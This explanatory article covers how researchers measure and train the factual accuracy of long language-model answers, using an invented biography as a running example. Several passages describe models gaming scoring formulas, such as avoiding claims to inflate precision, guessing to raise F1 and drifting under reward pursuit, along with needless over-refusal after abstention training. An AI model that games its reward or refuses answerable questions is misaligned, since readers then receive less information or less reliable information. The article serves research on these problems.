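# Supervising the factual accuracy of long language-model answers at scale

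## What does it mean to supervise the facts in a long answer?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or word fragment). It answers a question one token at a time, and current models can write several fluent paragraphs this way, but some of the statements in them are false. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Developers try to reduce hallucinations through further training, which requires supervision, a signal from people or another program that marks some outputs as better than others. Deciding what this signal should measure takes some work for a long-form answer, meaning a free-text reply of a paragraph or more that makes many factual statements and has no single reference answer.

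Suppose a user asks a model for a short biography of Henrike Solvander, an invented scientist, and the model replies:

> Henrike Solvander was a Swedish hydrologist. She came from Gävle, studied at Uppsala University and took her doctorate in 1938. She mapped the groundwater of Gotland and wrote the textbook *Water Under Limestone*. In 1952 she became head of the national hydrological office. She won the Nordic Geophysics Prize in 1961, taught for ten years in Toronto and died in 1987.

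A claim (some papers say "atomic fact") is one statement that a reader can check on its own. The paragraph makes ten claims. Suppose a reliable reference work covers Solvander's life and confirms seven of them.

| | Claim | Reference work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She was a Swedish hydrologist | Supports it |
| 2 | She came from Gävle | Supports it |
| 3 | She studied at Uppsala University | Supports it |
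| 4 | She took her doctorate in 1938 | Gives 1941 |
| 5 | She mapped the groundwater of Gotland | Supports it |
| 6 | She wrote *Water Under Limestone* | Supports it |
| 7 | She became head of the national hydrological office in 1952 | Supports it |
| 8 | She won the Nordic Geophysics Prize in 1961 | Lists no such prize |
| 9 | She taught for ten years in Toronto | Mentions no post abroad |
| 10 | She died in 1987 | Supports it |

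The second sentence of the biography is right about her home town and university but wrong about her doctorate. Such mixtures are common. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FACTSCORE* that 40% of the sentences in biographies by ChatGPT combined supported and unsupported information. A checker who could give only one verdict on the paragraph, or even one per sentence, would have to leave out much of what they know.

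"Supported" means that the available evidence backs a claim, which doesn't guarantee that the claim is true. Min and colleagues define support relative to a chosen knowledge source because sources can conflict. A true claim can also be unsupported. If Solvander had taught in Toronto but no available page recorded it, claim 9 would still fail. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) points out that a true claim without retrieved evidence gets the same label as a false one.

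### Answers with a known result

Most of this difficulty disappears when the answer is one line long. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Wei and colleagues kept a question only if two people independently gave the same answer. A grading program compares the model's reply with the stored answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Even so, Wei and colleagues estimated the benchmark's error rate at around 3%. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions after finding wrong reference answers and heavy duplication, including 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities.

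A maths answer is easier still to check. If the known result is 42, a few lines of code can compare the answer with it using almost no computation, and a program written by a model can be tested by running it. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2025) contrasts these tasks with long-form answers, for which no consistent and precise check exists. Nobody has a stored answer to "tell me about Henrike Solvander", since thousands of different paragraphs would be acceptable.

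Wei and colleagues leave open whether training on short questions would also make long answers more accurate. The biographies that Min and colleagues studied give some reason to doubt it, because claims late in an answer were markedly less accurate than early ones, and one-line questions cannot reveal that kind of error.

### Precision, detail and F1

Let T be the number of claims in an answer and S the number that the evidence supports. Four quantities follow:

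- Factual precision: P = S / T
- Detail level: S itself
- Recall at K: R = min(1, S / K)
- F1 at K: F1 = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

The precision measure comes from Min and colleagues, and the version of F1 at K used here comes from *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024). Recall ordinarily means the share of all relevant facts that the answer includes, but no one can list everything worth saying about a person. F1 at K instead measures recall against K, the number of supported claims at which an answer counts as complete. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

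Amatya and colleagues use K = 20 for biographies. With that value, the Solvander paragraph and two shorter versions of it score as follows.

| Version | T | S | P | R | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paragraph | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Without the prize and Toronto | 8 | 7 | 0.875 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| First sentence only | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Dropping two false claims improves both scores, but dropping nearly every claim gives perfect precision and an answer of little use. Precision alone therefore rewards saying little, because the safest way to avoid an error is to stop after the most certain claim. Chen and colleagues observe that one correct fact and fifty correct facts have the same precision, though producing fifty without an error is far harder. Real models can resemble the third row. When Amatya and colleagues tested FAITH, a training method that relies on short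 reference answers, the model trained with it averaged 0.4 supported claims per biography and had the highest precision and lowest F1 of the six models compared.

Length is no substitute for detail level, since a model can lengthen an answer with falsehoods.

F1 at K can reward guessing. As long as S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (T + K), so adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported exceeds half the current F1. For the full paragraph that threshold is 0.23, so a model that maximised F1 would add a guess about Solvander's marriage even if it had a 75% chance of being wrong. Wei and colleagues describe a related loophole in the F-score for short questions, and suggest an alternative that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and a fixed deduction for a wrong answer. If we apply this claim by claim to the three versions above,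 a deduction of 1 gives scores of 4, 6 and 1, so the trimmed paragraph scores highest. A deduction of 9 gives −20, −2 and 1, so the single sentence scores highest. Every scoring formula sets how many true statements are needed to offset a falsehood, and choosing that number is a judgement about what readers need.

The score also depends on K. With K = 10, the same full paragraph scores 0.70 instead of 0.47. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the tested models produce in a given domain. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which will generally be lower. F1 scores from different papers are therefore seldom comparable.

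None of these measures reflects whether a claim matters. Min and colleagues give every claim equal weight, so Solvander's profession counts as much as the year of her death. The measures also don't distinguish padding from useful claims. If the model added thirteen true statements about limestone aquifers, S would rise to 20, T to 23, and F1 to 0.93, but the reader would learn nothing more about Solvander. Amatya and colleagues call supported but irrelevant statements like these filler claims.

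### From a score to a training signal

Once someone can say which answers are better, there are several ways to train a model on that information. One is supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model examples to imitate. Each example pairs a prompt with a good answer, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of that answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, using about 13,000 prompts and answers that hired labellers had written. For Solvander, the example answer might be the paragraph with the doctorate corrected to 1941 and the prize and Toronto removed. Training uses only this finished text, so it includes no information that the model's own draft contained a false prize, and it gives the corrected date no more weight than any other token.

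A preference pair supplies some of that missing contrast. It is two answers to one prompt with the better one marked, in this case the trimmed paragraph over the full one. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings from labellers and used them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how well people would like an answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method (DPO) that skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. DPO compares how far training has moved each answer's probability from its starting value. If the better answer has become twice as likely and the worse one half as likely, the ratio between them has grown fourfold, and the training objective favours increasing it further. A pair is still a coarse signal because it ranks whole answers, so the model has to learn from many such pairs that the problem was the prize and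 Toronto, not the length.

The last form is a numerical reward. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This training is usually online, meaning that it scores new answers the model produces as it learns. Offline training, including the usual form of DPO, uses answers collected beforehand. The scorer can be a reward model or a verifier, which is an automated system that judges whether an answer or a claim agrees with evidence. Chen and colleagues use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, which samples several answers to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose the three Solvander versions form one group. With precision as the reward, the average is 0.86. The full paragraph scores 0.16 below it and the single sentence 0.14 above, so training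 favors the single sentence most. With F1 as the reward, the average is 0.35 and the single sentence scores 0.26 below it, so training makes that answer less likely.

A model that chases a reward can also wander far from the sensible writer it was at the start. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters among the results. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then maximises

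reward − λ × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where λ sets the price of drifting. In practice, Lambert explains, one takes an answer that the trained model has written and compares the log-probabilities that the two models give it. Say the one-sentence biography had a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the starting model and has now reached 1 in 10. The log of that hundredfold increase is 4.6, and with λ = 0.1 the charge is 0.46, more than the 0.30 of precision that the short answer gains over the full paragraph. The penalty would hold the model back in this case. It would do so without any regard to truth, however, since it charges just as much for an unfamiliar correct answer as for an unfamiliar false one. DPO contains the same restraint in the form of a built-in strength parameter.

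### Refusing, withholding, and where the facts come from

A model unsure about Solvander can decline the whole question, which loses seven good claims along with three bad ones. It can also leave out the Toronto post, or write that she may have taught there, and keep the rest. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusal to answer a query and treats it as a spectrum, with expressions of uncertainty between a full answer and a full refusal. For long answers, the useful distinction is between refusing the whole question and claim-level abstention, which omits or softens a single statement.

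Researchers score refusals inconsistently because precision is undefined when T = 0. Min and colleagues average only over prompts that the model answered, so ChatGPT's refusal of 14% of their biographies did not lower its score. Amatya and colleagues assign zero precision to any answer without claims. Under that convention, the FAITH model's precision on a set of general instructions was 0.101; without the empty answers, it would have been 0.781. Hedged claims are also awkward to score. SimpleQA's grader marks a wrong answer as incorrect even if the model hedges it.

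It also matters where the model gets its facts. The model wrote Solvander's biography from memory, meaning whatever its parameters retained from training. A model summarising a supplied document must instead stay faithful to that text, which may itself be wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested the two abilities separately. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on staying within a document and 30.7% on recall from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%. The question sets differ, so the percentages can't be compared directly across tasks, but the reversed order of the two models suggests that these are separate skills.

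Researchers disagree about what counts as a "hallucination". Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, reserve the word for output that conflicts with the training data or the user's input. On their definition, a model whose training ended in 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses the word for statements that are false about the world, as does most work on supervising long answers. That work is mainly about recall from memory. The model that wrote the Toronto claim could not look anything up, though the verifier may search the web or read Wikipedia to check it.

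## Why does teaching a model to say "I don't know" need labels made for that model?

A model that answers from memory should state the facts it can recall and decline to answer otherwise, but models differ in which facts they can recall. Suppose two models are each asked "When did Henrike Solvander take her doctorate?" ten times. Model A gives the correct year, 1941, nine times. Model B names eight different years and never gets it right. A good training example would pair the question with "1941" for Model A and with "I don't know" for Model B. An annotator can look up the year in a reference work, but that won't show whether either model can recall it.

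Researchers usually say that a model "knows" a fact if it produces the fact when asked. Such knowledge comes in degrees, but if we treat it as all or nothing for now, a training example can have one of four effects.

| | Example gives the true answer | Example gives "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Model can recall the fact | Practice in recall | Needless refusal |
| Model can't recall the fact | Guessing | Appropriate abstention |

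Supervised fine-tuning can teach Model B to guess because it can make "1941" more probable in two ways. Model B can store this one date, or it can become more likely to answer any question about a doctorate with a plausible year. The second change also makes it more likely to guess for other scientists whose dates it never stored. Model A faces the opposite risk if an annotator assumes that no model could know such an obscure date and writes "I don't know", because that label trains it to refuse a question it would have answered correctly.

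### The behaviour-cloning account

Behaviour cloning means training a system to reproduce what human experts did, and supervised fine-tuning is one form of it. In *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, Gao (2021) argued that the method goes wrong whenever the expert and the model know different things. If the expert knows more, the model copies the expert's confidence and guesses the missing information. When the expert knows less, the model learns to answer as if it knew no more than the expert. Gao considered the guessing more dangerous, especially because it happens without warning.

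John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead developer of ChatGPT, made the case for model-specific labels in a Berkeley lecture on 19 April 2023, which Berkeley News covered in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to a summary of his reasoning by The Decoder, a technology news site, a pretrained network resembles a store of facts, and fine-tuning teaches it an operation on that store. If a training question asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the store contains the answer, the model learns to look facts up and report them. If the question asks for the title of the Han Solo spin-off and the store lacks it, the model learns to make something up, even though the target answer, *Solo*, is correct. Conversely, according to the summary, training on incorrect answers can cause a network to withhold information. "I don't know" would be one such incorrect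 answer when the network could recall the fact.

Schulman pointed out that the people who write training answers usually don't know what information the network contains. Answers generated by another model aren't based on that information either, so he predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more often.

Schulman proposed using imitation to teach a model how to express doubt, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. Reinforcement learning suits the second task because it scores the model's own answers, so the model's success rate determines whether answering scores better on average than refusing. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested such a scheme on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. A correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 3, and "I don't know"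 scored 0. If the model has probability p of being right, an answer earns 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 on average, which beats a refusal only when p exceeds 0.6. The trained model abstained more as questions became less familiar. When a refusal also lost 3 points, the model guessed instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala criticises ordinary post-training for penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

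With rewards like these, nobody has to decide in advance what the model knows. But a person or an automated grader must still judge every answer the model writes during training, which is easy for trivia and hard for biographies.

### What happens when training goes beyond the model's knowledge

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the guessing claim in a controlled experiment. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions generated from the Wikidata database. To find out what the model knew, they collected 170 answers to each question, 17 from each of ten different prompts. They classed a question as unknown if none of its answers was correct, and 36% of questions were unknown. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions. Every target answer was true,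 so the sets differed only in how well they matched the model's knowledge.

The trained model did worse on new questions as the share of unknown examples grew, but most of the damage came late in training. PaLM 2-S learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes, when the model had memorised everything, those examples did serious harm. In a linear model fitted across the runs, a training set made up entirely of memorised unknown examples lowers accuracy by 8.3 points, while one made up entirely of memorised known examples raises it by 7.3. By that estimate, memorising the unknown half of a mixed set should lower accuracy by about 4 points, and the measured fall was from 43.0% to 38.8%.

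Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the training data, which would be expected if the model had become more likely to guess. Part of the harm may have a narrower cause, since *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that after a model learns new facts, the names in the answers it learned become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

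Gekhman and colleagues also tested the proposed fix. In the half-known, half-unknown training set, they replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The trained model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22. Correct answers also fell, from 43 to about 36, so even training on labels made for this model led it to refuse some questions it could have answered correctly.

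A model that can't work out the answers to a group of training questions can still reduce its error by learning what answers in that group tend to look like. Kang and colleagues propose that the model falls back on this "blind guess" whenever a later question is unfamiliar, which would explain why the targets for unknown questions matter so much. In one experiment with four-option questions, they made the target B or C for every unfamiliar training example. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C, whatever the right answer was.

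Kang and colleagues' experiment on TriviaQA, a collection of short trivia questions, is their most direct evidence on whether labels must fit the model. They sampled 12 answers per question from Llama 2 7B to measure how familiar each question was to the model. They then trained one version to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more as test questions became less familiar. Another version trained on just as many "I don't know" targets, but these were assigned without regard to familiarity, and its answers showed no such pattern. The difference therefore came from which questions were given "I don't know" as the target.

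### Training a model on its own text

Those experiments used short answers. Newman and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, extended the question to biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. For biographies, they compared training on the openings of people's Wikipedia articles with training on biographies the model wrote itself, ten for each of 7,207 people.

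Newman and colleagues split the model's own text into claims and removed doubtful ones with one of two filters. The external filter kept claims that a small verifier judged to follow from the Wikipedia article. The internal filter kept claims that a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, predicted to be true. They treat the probe's predictions as a measure of what the model believes. They also cut the versions of each training example to the same number of claims. The table gives the percentage of supported claims in biographies of people who were not in the training data.

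| Training text | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Model's own, random claims kept | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Model's own, external filter | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| Model's own, internal filter | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

Filtered text from the model worked better as training data than Wikipedia text, although it contained more errors. The internal filter also beat the external one here, even though the external filter produced more accurate training data. Newman and colleagues think the Wikipedia text did worse because it included claims unfamiliar to the models. This explanation fits the results on short answers. Filtering the Wikipedia text with the probe also raised Mistral's score from 54.9% to 66.9%.

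The table makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Before training, Mistral made about 63 claims per biography. After training with the internal filter, it made 10.5 and refused 29% of prompts. Multiplying by precision gives roughly 19 supported claims before and 8 after, so the model became more reliable largely by making fewer claims. Keeping a random selection of claims also raised precision considerably, which suggests that shorter training text accounts for a good part of the gain.

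The internal filter also needs labels. Each model needed its own probe, and Newman and colleagues trained the biography probes on automatically labelled claims about 250 other people. Llama 2's probe rejected every claim in the Wikipedia text, so a probe can be an unreliable measure of what a model knows.

### The short-answer shortcut

When a question has a stored answer, a developer can easily check whether a model knows it by sampling the model several times and labeling the question known if enough of its answers match, and unknown otherwise. The developer then keeps the answers to known questions in the training set and replaces the other answers with "I don't know". Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) took ten samples per question in *Alignment for Honesty*. They also measured over-conservativeness, meaning refusals on questions that the model could previously answer. On general requests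 such as summaries and creative writing, GPT-4 rated one of their trained models 8.61 out of 10 for helpfulness, against 8.62 for the original, so learning to refuse had little effect on unrelated tasks.

R-Tuning, a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues, uses only one model answer per question in its basic form. It compares that answer with the stored one and adds a statement of certainty or uncertainty to the training example. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes a version in which the model wrote its own questions about passages from its pretraining data, answered each question several times and graded the answers against the passage. When its answers to a question were consistently informative but wrong, it generated a refusal to train on.

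Labels based on only a few samples are noisy. A model with a 5% chance of producing the right answer will miss it in all of ten independent tries about 60% of the time, but almost never in all of 170. The threshold for counting a fact as known also matters. Gekhman and colleagues graded known questions by how reliably PaLM 2-S answered them. Training on facts that it recalled only sometimes gave 43.6% accuracy, against 40.5% for facts that it always recalled. A strict threshold would have turned the less certain facts into refusals and so discarded the more useful examples.

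### Why the shortcut fails for long answers

If a model writes Solvander's biography ten times, the answers will make different claims. Six might give a year for her doctorate, with four different years among them, while two mention a prize and one mentions Toronto. With no stored biography to compare them against, someone has to check every claim. Even then, a claim that appears once shows little about how reliably the model recalls the fact. To measure that reliability, a developer would have to match claims about the same fact across answers, or turn each claim into a short question and sample the model again.

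The training target is also harder to produce for a long answer. "I don't know" can replace a whole short answer, but a good target for Solvander keeps her home town and university and omits Toronto. Another model would need a different selection. Kang and colleagues note that such targets can be expensive to collect. Gekhman and colleagues leave it to future work to adapt their sampling method to long answers.

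Human checking alone would cost a great deal. Min and colleagues put it at about $4 per answer in 2023. A collection of 7,000 prompts with ten answers each, close to the size of Newman and colleagues' biography set, would cost

7,000 × 10 × $4 = $280,000

for one model and one pass. Labels for three models, the number that Newman and colleagues trained, would come to $840,000. They used an automated verifier instead.

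Labelling questions once may not be enough, because training changes what a model can recall. In an extreme case, Gekhman and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S only on facts it didn't know, then tested it on questions it had reliably answered before. It still got 95.6% of them right after a short period of training, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the data, so a "known" label from before training would have been wrong for nearly half of them. With a natural mixture of known and unknown facts, accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 95.5%, so labels don't necessarily need to be remade after every round. The "unknown" labels remained mostly accurate, since the model never answered more than 3.2% of the unknown questions correctly with any of these training sets.

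Switching to a new base model is a bigger change than another round of fine-tuning, because the new model's pretraining data and size may both differ. The developer has to sample new answers from it to find out which old labels still apply.

### Getting by with fewer labels

In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked how many correctness labels a model needs. Their method, EliCal, is based on the idea that these labels teach a model both to express a level of confidence and to match that level to its actual accuracy. Only the matching requires knowing whether the model's answers are correct.

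EliCal samples 20 answers to a question and measures the share that agree with the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token. It then trains a small added component to predict that share from the question alone. The models were generally overconfident by this measure, but agreement correlated strongly with accuracy. EliCal then uses a small set of questions with correctness labels to correct the confidence scores.

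To test EliCal, Ni and colleagues built HonestyBench, which has 567,647 training questions and 21 answers to each question from each of three models. Training on correctness labels for all these questions set the upper bound for matching confidence to accuracy, and EliCal reached about 98% of it with 1,000 labels. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions outside the training data, EliCal also did better than training on correctness labels alone.

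If 1,000 prompts were also enough for long answers, checking ten answers to each by hand would cost $40,000 instead of $280,000. But Ni and colleagues tested only short answers, and EliCal produces one score per question before the model writes anything. A single score for Solvander's biography can't rate her university and the post in Toronto separately. Each model also still needs its own labels, which is why HonestyBench contains a separate set for each of its three models.

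### Could abstention data transfer between models?

Some questions have no good answer for any model, so labels for them should transfer easily between models. For example, if a question asks for the right dose of a drug for a dog but leaves out the dog's weight, it can be labelled unanswerable without sampling a model. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gathers more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Most of these labels depend only on the question, but the labels for questions about recent events depend on when a model's training data end.

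A model that has learned to say "I don't know" can still lose that ability with further training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, using an automated judge that was 88% accurate on a hand-labelled sample. To measure the effect of reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, they compared two reasoning models with the models each was built from. Appropriate abstention fell by 24% on average. It also fell on maths and science questions, where the reasoning models often invented information that the questions left out.

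Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in Tülu 3, an open series of models saved at successive stages of training. Abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then worsened during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. They suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers makes models less likely to express uncertainty. A developer who adds a reasoning stage would therefore have to retest abstention, even if the original labels worked for every model.

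Generic refusals can still help several models. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, replaced the answers in 2.5% of the fine-tuning data with stock abstention phrases and trained four open models. For OLMo2-7B, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained rose from 46.9% to 50.2% when they rewrote random examples, and to 63.3% when they rewrote the examples they estimated most affected this model's abstention. However, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77.0% to 67.7%. The best examples to rewrite also varied between models, so the wording of a refusal seems to transfer better than the choice of which examples to rewrite.

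Models trained on similar web text probably share many gaps in factual knowledge, so "I don't know" is probably the right answer for most of them when asked about someone who appears on a single web page. Newman and colleagues used name counts in one public text collection as a stand-in for counts in the pretraining data of all their models, and generally found that the internal filter helped most with the rarest names. Rarity may therefore be a rough guide that needs no labels, but it isn't enough for moderately rare names, where one model may recall a fact that another doesn't.

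Kang and colleagues compared labels made for the model being trained with labels made for another model, using long answers. They trained two reward models from Llama 2 7B, one on labelled answers from Llama 2 itself and the other on labelled answers from GPT-3.5 to the same prompts. The labels were generated automatically, adding 2 points for each true claim and subtracting 3 for each false one. They then used each reward model to train Llama 2 further.

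| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Rewards learned from GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Rewards learned from Llama 2's own answers | 64% | 80% |

The reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers greatly overrated unfamiliar text. Kang and colleagues explain that data from another model can include highly scored claims that the reward model lacks the knowledge to verify, which teaches it to score unfamiliar claims highly whether or not they are true. The GPT-3.5 labels still helped, but they improved biographies only about a third as much as Llama 2's own labels did, and plot summaries about a quarter as much.

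## Why are long answers hard to check, even for people?

Splitting a paragraph into claims, looking up each one and writing down the result all take judgement, though the table of Henrike Solvander's ten claims made these steps look simple. Some faults don't show up in a list of claims at all.

### Claims that depend on context

The sentence "In 1952 she became head of the national hydrological office" doesn't identify the woman or the country on its own. A checker has to add Solvander's name and guess that the office was Sweden's from the biography's first sentence, which calls her Swedish. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes testing such guesses by whether a group of readers would probably agree on the interpretation. "They will update the policy next year" fails this test unless the surrounding text identifies the people, the policy and the year.

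A checker also has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. "Taught for ten years in Toronto" counted as one claim in the table, but it could be split into two, that she taught there and that she did so for ten years. If she taught there for only four years, the phrase scores 0 out of 1 when counted as one claim and 1 out of 2 when split. Some statements can't be broken down into simple claims. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. A checker can easily split off and verify "Johnson was impeached", but the claim about the precedent is still as complicated as before.

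### Facts mixed with opinion

Suppose the model wrote that Solvander "wrote the influential textbook *Water Under Limestone*". A checker can confirm from a library catalogue that she wrote it, but there is no agreed standard for how many readers make a book influential. The checker could ignore the adjective, reject the whole claim or look for a reviewer who used the same word. Min and colleagues found this problem when PerplexityAI, a search-based system, copied a journalist's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman as if it were fact. Five of the 30 unsupported PerplexityAI claims they examined were subjective.

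Vague claims are similarly hard to check. Song and colleagues' annotators could not verify a claim that a journal had published "a systematic review" in 2019 on sex differences in the effects of nicotine, because the claim didn't specify which review.

The number of claims a checker has to verify depends on the task. Song and colleagues found about 2.1 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's biographies, 0.9 in its answers to prompts that ChatGPT users had shared, and 0.03 in its stories.

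### Claims without evidence

Like most failed claims, the Toronto claim failed only because no source mentions it. Song and colleagues had three annotators compare 320 claims from model answers with up to ten Google results each. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted nine (2.8%), and were inconclusive for the other 42%. If a developer treated every unsupported claim in that sample as false, 94% of the claims labeled false would be inconclusive ones.

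Min and colleagues estimated how often such labels are wrong. They took 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and that Wikipedia didn't support, then searched the rest of the web. Three were true, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere that appears in Google Books but not in her Wikipedia article. Because the sample was small, the actual share of wrong labels could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

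A fact's absence is stronger evidence in some sources than in others. If a reference work prints a full list of Solvander's awards and the Nordic Geophysics Prize isn't on it, that is a good reason to think she never won it. A short entry that mentions no post abroad is much weaker evidence that she never held one in Toronto.

### True claims that mislead together

Suppose Solvander's textbook, *Water Under Limestone*, came out in 1949 and earned her the job of head of the hydrological office. An answer saying that she became head of the office and then wrote the textbook would reverse cause and effect, even though she did both.

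Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested checking methods on this kind of distortion. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, break each one into events. They then shuffled the events and had the model write a fluent new summary in the wrong order. They measured how often a method scored the true summary above the misleading one in a randomly chosen pair. An automated version of Min and colleagues' claim-by-claim method did so 50.5% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

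Shared names can have a similar effect. If a pianist also called Henrike Solvander taught in Toronto, a checker could find good evidence for the Toronto claim and wrongly apply it to the hydrologist. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found that four widely used open models tended to mix up people or things that share a name. The models scored more than 10% lower on a measure that accounts for these mix-ups.

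### Missing facts

Suppose the office dismissed Solvander in 1958 for inventing measurements. The biography goes straight from her appointment in 1952 to her prize in 1961, and checking its ten claims would not reveal the gap. Min and colleagues give a real example, a biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) argues that leaving out key information can do as much harm as stating something false.

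Counting omissions requires a list of what the answer should have included. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds such a list from retrieved sources and weights each fact by its relevance and importance. By this method, current models did much better on precision than on recall, though they covered the most important facts more reliably than the full list. The result depends on the sources, so an answer that omits the dismissal is not penalized if none of them mentions it. Two good biographers would also disagree about what belongs on the list. *LongRecall* (2025) calls measuring completeness in fully open-ended settings a "grand challenge" that is still ahead.

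### The FActScore human study

Min and colleagues chose a task that avoids many of these difficulties: writing biographies. Biographies consist mostly of specific, objective statements, and their subjects can vary in nationality, profession and fame. Wikipedia covers such people reasonably well and contains few contradictions. The researchers sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread over five levels of rarity and four regions, and asked three systems for a biography of each. ChatGPT and an earlier OpenAI model, InstructGPT, answered from memory, while PerplexityAI searched the web.

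Annotators first revised the claims that InstructGPT had drafted from each biography, splitting claims in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. A second group then marked each claim as irrelevant, supported by English Wikipedia or not supported. "Irrelevant" covered claims about the wrong person and details that depended on an unsupported claim. For example, if Solvander never won the Nordic Geophysics Prize, annotators have little reason to check which society awards it.

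The annotators were Upwork freelancers who earned $15 to $25 an hour. Those in the second group listed fact-checking as their expertise, and everyone took a two-hour qualification test. Each task contained all three biographies of one person, which saved time. Checking still cost $4 per answer, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. At those wages, $4 pays for 10 to 16 minutes of work, or less than half a minute for each of the 34 claims in an average answer.

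The table covers only the biographies that each system actually wrote. Irrelevant claims count against precision.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Claims per answer | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Supported (factual precision) | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Not supported | 43.4% | 32.1% | 12.2% |
| Irrelevant | 14.1% | 9.7% | 16.3% |
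| Agreement between annotators | 96% | 90% | 88% |

PerplexityAI lost more precision to irrelevant claims than to unsupported ones, in part because it often copied search results that had little to do with the prompt. If irrelevant claims didn't count, its precision would rise to about 85% and ChatGPT's to about 65%, widening the gap from 13 points to 21. PerplexityAI's citations didn't indicate accuracy, since 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones had citations. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people it wrote about became less well known.

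The agreement figures come from the 10% of tasks that two annotators completed independently. Min and colleagues attribute about 70% of the disagreements to debatable claims, such as whether Boseman "was a producer" when he had produced one music video, and another 21% to plain mistakes. Careful people can therefore check biographies fairly consistently, but these biographies were relatively easy to check. In a 2026 audit, two annotators agreed on only 78% of claims.

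### Longer answers are less precise

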